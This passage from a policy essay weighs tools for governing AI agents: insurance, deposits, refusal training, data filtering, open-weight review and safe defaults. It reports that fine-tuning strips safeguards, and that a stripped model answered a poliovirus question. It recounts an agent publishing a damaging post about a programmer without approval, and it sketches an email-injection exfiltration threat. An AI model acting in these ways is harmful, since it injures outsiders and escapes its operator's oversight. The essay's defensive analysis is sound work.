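Insurance could pay victims when an operator can't. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers can also make agents safer by charging careful customers less. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so the paper's optimism about the market calls for some caution, but its description of current cover is unflattering to the industry.

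Most of the risk falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues call this silent coverage, and expect insurers and customers to fight over it in court. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A few specialists sell explicit AI cover with limits of up to $50 million, though it is expensive and often narrow.

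*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they advertised cover for 53% of the combinations, excluded 20%, and were unclear on the rest. These figures come from public statements, many of them marketing, and don't show what an insurer would pay on a claim. Leung and colleagues found no explicit cover for "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI without their employer's approval. If an employee installs OpenClaw on an office laptop without approval, the firm could be uninsured for any resulting losses.

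Insurers would want to know whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, which systems it can reach, and how its owner tests changes. Trout and colleagues hope to automate these checks for small businesses using data from model hosts and cloud providers. An operator running an open-weight model at home has no such data, and may have to pay for a manual inspection or go without insurance. Li, an actuary, considers agents hard to price because they leave sparse records and don't behave the same way every time.

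Insurance doesn't solve anonymity, because an insurer needs to know its customer and a victim needs to know which policy to claim on. An agent could carry an insurance number that worked like a car's number plate, so that a victim could claim without learning the owner's name. But operators would have to buy the policy first, and insurance normally excludes deliberate harm.

A deposit comes closer to working when the operator is unknown. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as security for damages. A service could hold the money and use it to pay a victim without finding the operator. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested a simpler charge, a $100 fee for each code change an agent submits.

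Someone would still have to judge claims against the deposit, and a $100 deposit would cover very little of the harm from a defamatory article. A deposit large enough to cover that harm would exclude most hobbyists. Deposits seem most useful against spam, where a small sum per account adds up for an operator with thousands of agents.

### Duties before a model is released

A developer can build protections into an open-weight model before publishing it. Every downloaded copy includes these protections, but an operator can remove them by retraining the model.

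Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Research in 2025 and 2026 has generally found that brief fine-tuning can remove much of this behaviour, even from models designed to resist it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says this sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

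Refusals are still useful against careless operators, who have no reason to remove them. They are less useful when the harmful act resembles ordinary work. In the MJ Rathbun case, the agent looked up a programmer and wrote a critical blog post, which are both normal tasks.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is a more durable safeguard, because the model never learns the material. In 2025 experiments on biological-weapons knowledge, models trained this way withstood much more fine-tuning than models that had only learned to refuse. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt, which is a serious limitation for agents that can search the web.

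The method may do less against hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material from training cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Much of what a hacker needs is probably ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at its main task. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can also try to train the missing material back in.

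Developers can also make a model mark its output, for instance with a statistical pattern in its choice of words. The program that runs the model often adds this pattern, so an operator with a downloaded copy can leave it out. A developer can instead train the pattern into the weights, but in 2025 tests, later fine-tuning often weakened or erased it. Rewriting the text with another model can also remove the pattern. Even a mark that survives identifies only the model, which thousands of people may be running.

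### The exemption of open-weight models from US review

The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release apparently leaves out open-weight models. The framework took shape in August 2026, and the government has published little about it. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which began as opposition to possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

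Supporters of the exemption argue that malicious users can alter a model after it has been reviewed. They also consider a ban on a model that fails review unenforceable, since people around the world can copy the weights within minutes. They argue that American companies and researchers would lose access while criminals kept it. Supporters add that open-weight models let small firms compete with the largest laboratories and adapt models to their own needs.

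MacCarthy replies that ordinary use of open-weight models poses significant and foreseeable risks, as it does with closed models, and that developers shouldn't leave out safeguards just because users can remove them. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new version from testing because its weights will be public. A ban would still have some effect, since the US could order Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the large cloud companies to stop offering a model that had failed testing.

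MacCarthy's claim that closed models have the same weakness, since people can fine-tune them too, is less convincing. Customers usually fine-tune a closed model through its maker, which can inspect the training data and close the account, but nobody has that control over a downloaded copy. The comparison with gun bans is also imperfect, because each copy of a gun costs money to make, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

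The two sides are closer on testing than on bans. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by the founder of the web software Drupal, supports open weights but says model creators should be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. It would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The essay accepts that publication may be the last moment when anyone controls the model.

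That is a good reason to test open-weight models before release, since a developer can later repair or withdraw a closed model but not every downloaded copy of an open one. It doesn't justify blocking models for lesser dangers. No plausible review would have blocked a model because it could write a blog post like MJ Rathbun's. A ban enforced through cloud companies would have some effect on the largest models, which most operators can't run at home.

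### Safe defaults in agent software

The makers of agent software choose its default settings. They could turn on logging, attach an agent identifier and require approval for risky actions. These defaults would help even if nobody knew who the operator was, because they would prevent some accidents.

OpenClaw already keeps logs by default, and Chinese authorities advise users to leave logging on. Its default SOUL.md is less cautious. The file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to inform the user of any change, but a written instruction can't ensure that the agent does so. A safer program would save each proposed change and apply it only after the operator approves it.

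Yao proposes a broader standard for developers, under which an agent would have to describe and get approval for any action that is irreversible, costs significant money, has legal consequences or affects other people. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask before some technical steps, such as running a command. Yao would extend this to legally significant steps, such as publishing factual claims about a person. Long-running agents would also have to check periodically that they were still pursuing the user's goal, since permission given once at installation offers little protection months later.

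Requiring approval works only if operators pay attention. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask, and would probably have turned the approval prompts off. Yao would let users knowingly relax some controls, but would still expect a new warning before an agent published damaging claims about someone.

Trout and colleagues describe another useful default, the "rule of two". An agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, opening private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important internal changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious email and then send its owner's files to the sender. The translator's agent needs all three to answer clients, so it should ask the translator before using the third.

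The rule of two mainly protects the operator. According to the operator, MJ Rathbun's agent read public websites and published online but had no access to personal data. It complied with the rule and still harmed Shambaugh, so protecting outsiders requires a separate check on publication.

Anyone can publish a fork of open-source agent software. Some forks may keep all the safe settings and only add support for another language, but a developer may also remove the logs and identifiers by changing a few lines of code and advertise this as a feature. Lawmakers could apply the same duties to companies that distribute forks, but they would struggle to enforce them against anonymous developers. Default settings would therefore improve the behaviour of most careless operators but do little about malicious ones.

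These duties should also take account of who maintains the software. *Responsibility follows control* compares open-weight models with Drupal, a project that isn't responsible for every fraudulent website built with its code but does fix security flaws and warn users. The comparison suits agent software at least as well. Shipping with safe defaults is a similarly limited duty for an agent project, which could not monitor everyone who uses its code.

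### Dangerous services and stronger targets

Some of the worst harms require a product that few companies supply. Someone who wanted to make poliovirus, for example, would need materials and laboratory work beyond any text a model gave them. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and refuse dangerous orders. This check works the same way whether the order comes from a human, a hosted agent or a self-run one, and it doesn't require the customer's name.

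The company can also check that the customer works for a real laboratory. This check is less reliable because agents may be able to forge or steal identity documents, as Chan and colleagues note. Customers could also divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, much as an operator can divide a scam among model hosts. The rules would therefore have to cover every supplier, and suppliers would need a way to compare suspicious orders. The loss of privacy is modest, since few people ever order DNA.

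Likely targets can defend themselves against agents without knowing who sent them. An open-weight model has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, so browser makers have a stronger reason to shorten the time between publishing a fix and updating users. Banks can hold a first large payment to a new account for a day. Sites that offer add-ons can scan them before distributing them. Li cites a review that found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection by February 2026, affecting more than 9,000 installations.

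These defences also work against human attackers, so they are worth paying for even if forecasts about agents prove wrong. But they move the cost from the person who runs a harmful agent to everyone it might harm, including volunteer projects that can't afford a bank's security staff. There is also no technical defence against an attack on someone's reputation. A web host can remove a false article quickly, but removal may destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account to preserve a public record.

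### Comparing the tools

The scores in the table run from 0 (little or no effect) to 3 (strong effect). They are rough judgements, based on the evidence above, of the effect each tool would have if governments applied it competently.

| Tool | Careless operators | Malicious operators | Privacy cost | Does it depend on identifying the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 2 | 1 | Low until a court orders disclosure | Yes |
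| Strict liability | 2 | 1 | Low until a court orders disclosure | Yes |
| Lower liability for operators with identifiers and logs | 2 for businesses, 1 for hobbyists | 0 | Medium, because of the logs | Yes |
| Insurance | 2 for businesses, 1 for hobbyists | 0 | Medium, because insurers inspect the agent | Yes, at least by the insurer |
| Deposits | 1 | 1, mainly against spam | Low | No |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 2 | 1 | None | No |
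| Removal of dangerous training material | 1 | 2 in biology, 1 in hacking | None | No |
| Marks in outputs | 1 | 0 | Low | No, but they don't reveal the operator |
| Review before release | 1 | 1, or 2 for mass-casualty harm | None | No |
| Safe defaults in agent software | 3 | 0 | Low if logs stay with the operator | No |
| Rules for dangerous services | 3 | 2 | Medium, but for few people | Only for customer checks |
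| Stronger defences at likely targets | 2 | 2 | Low | No |
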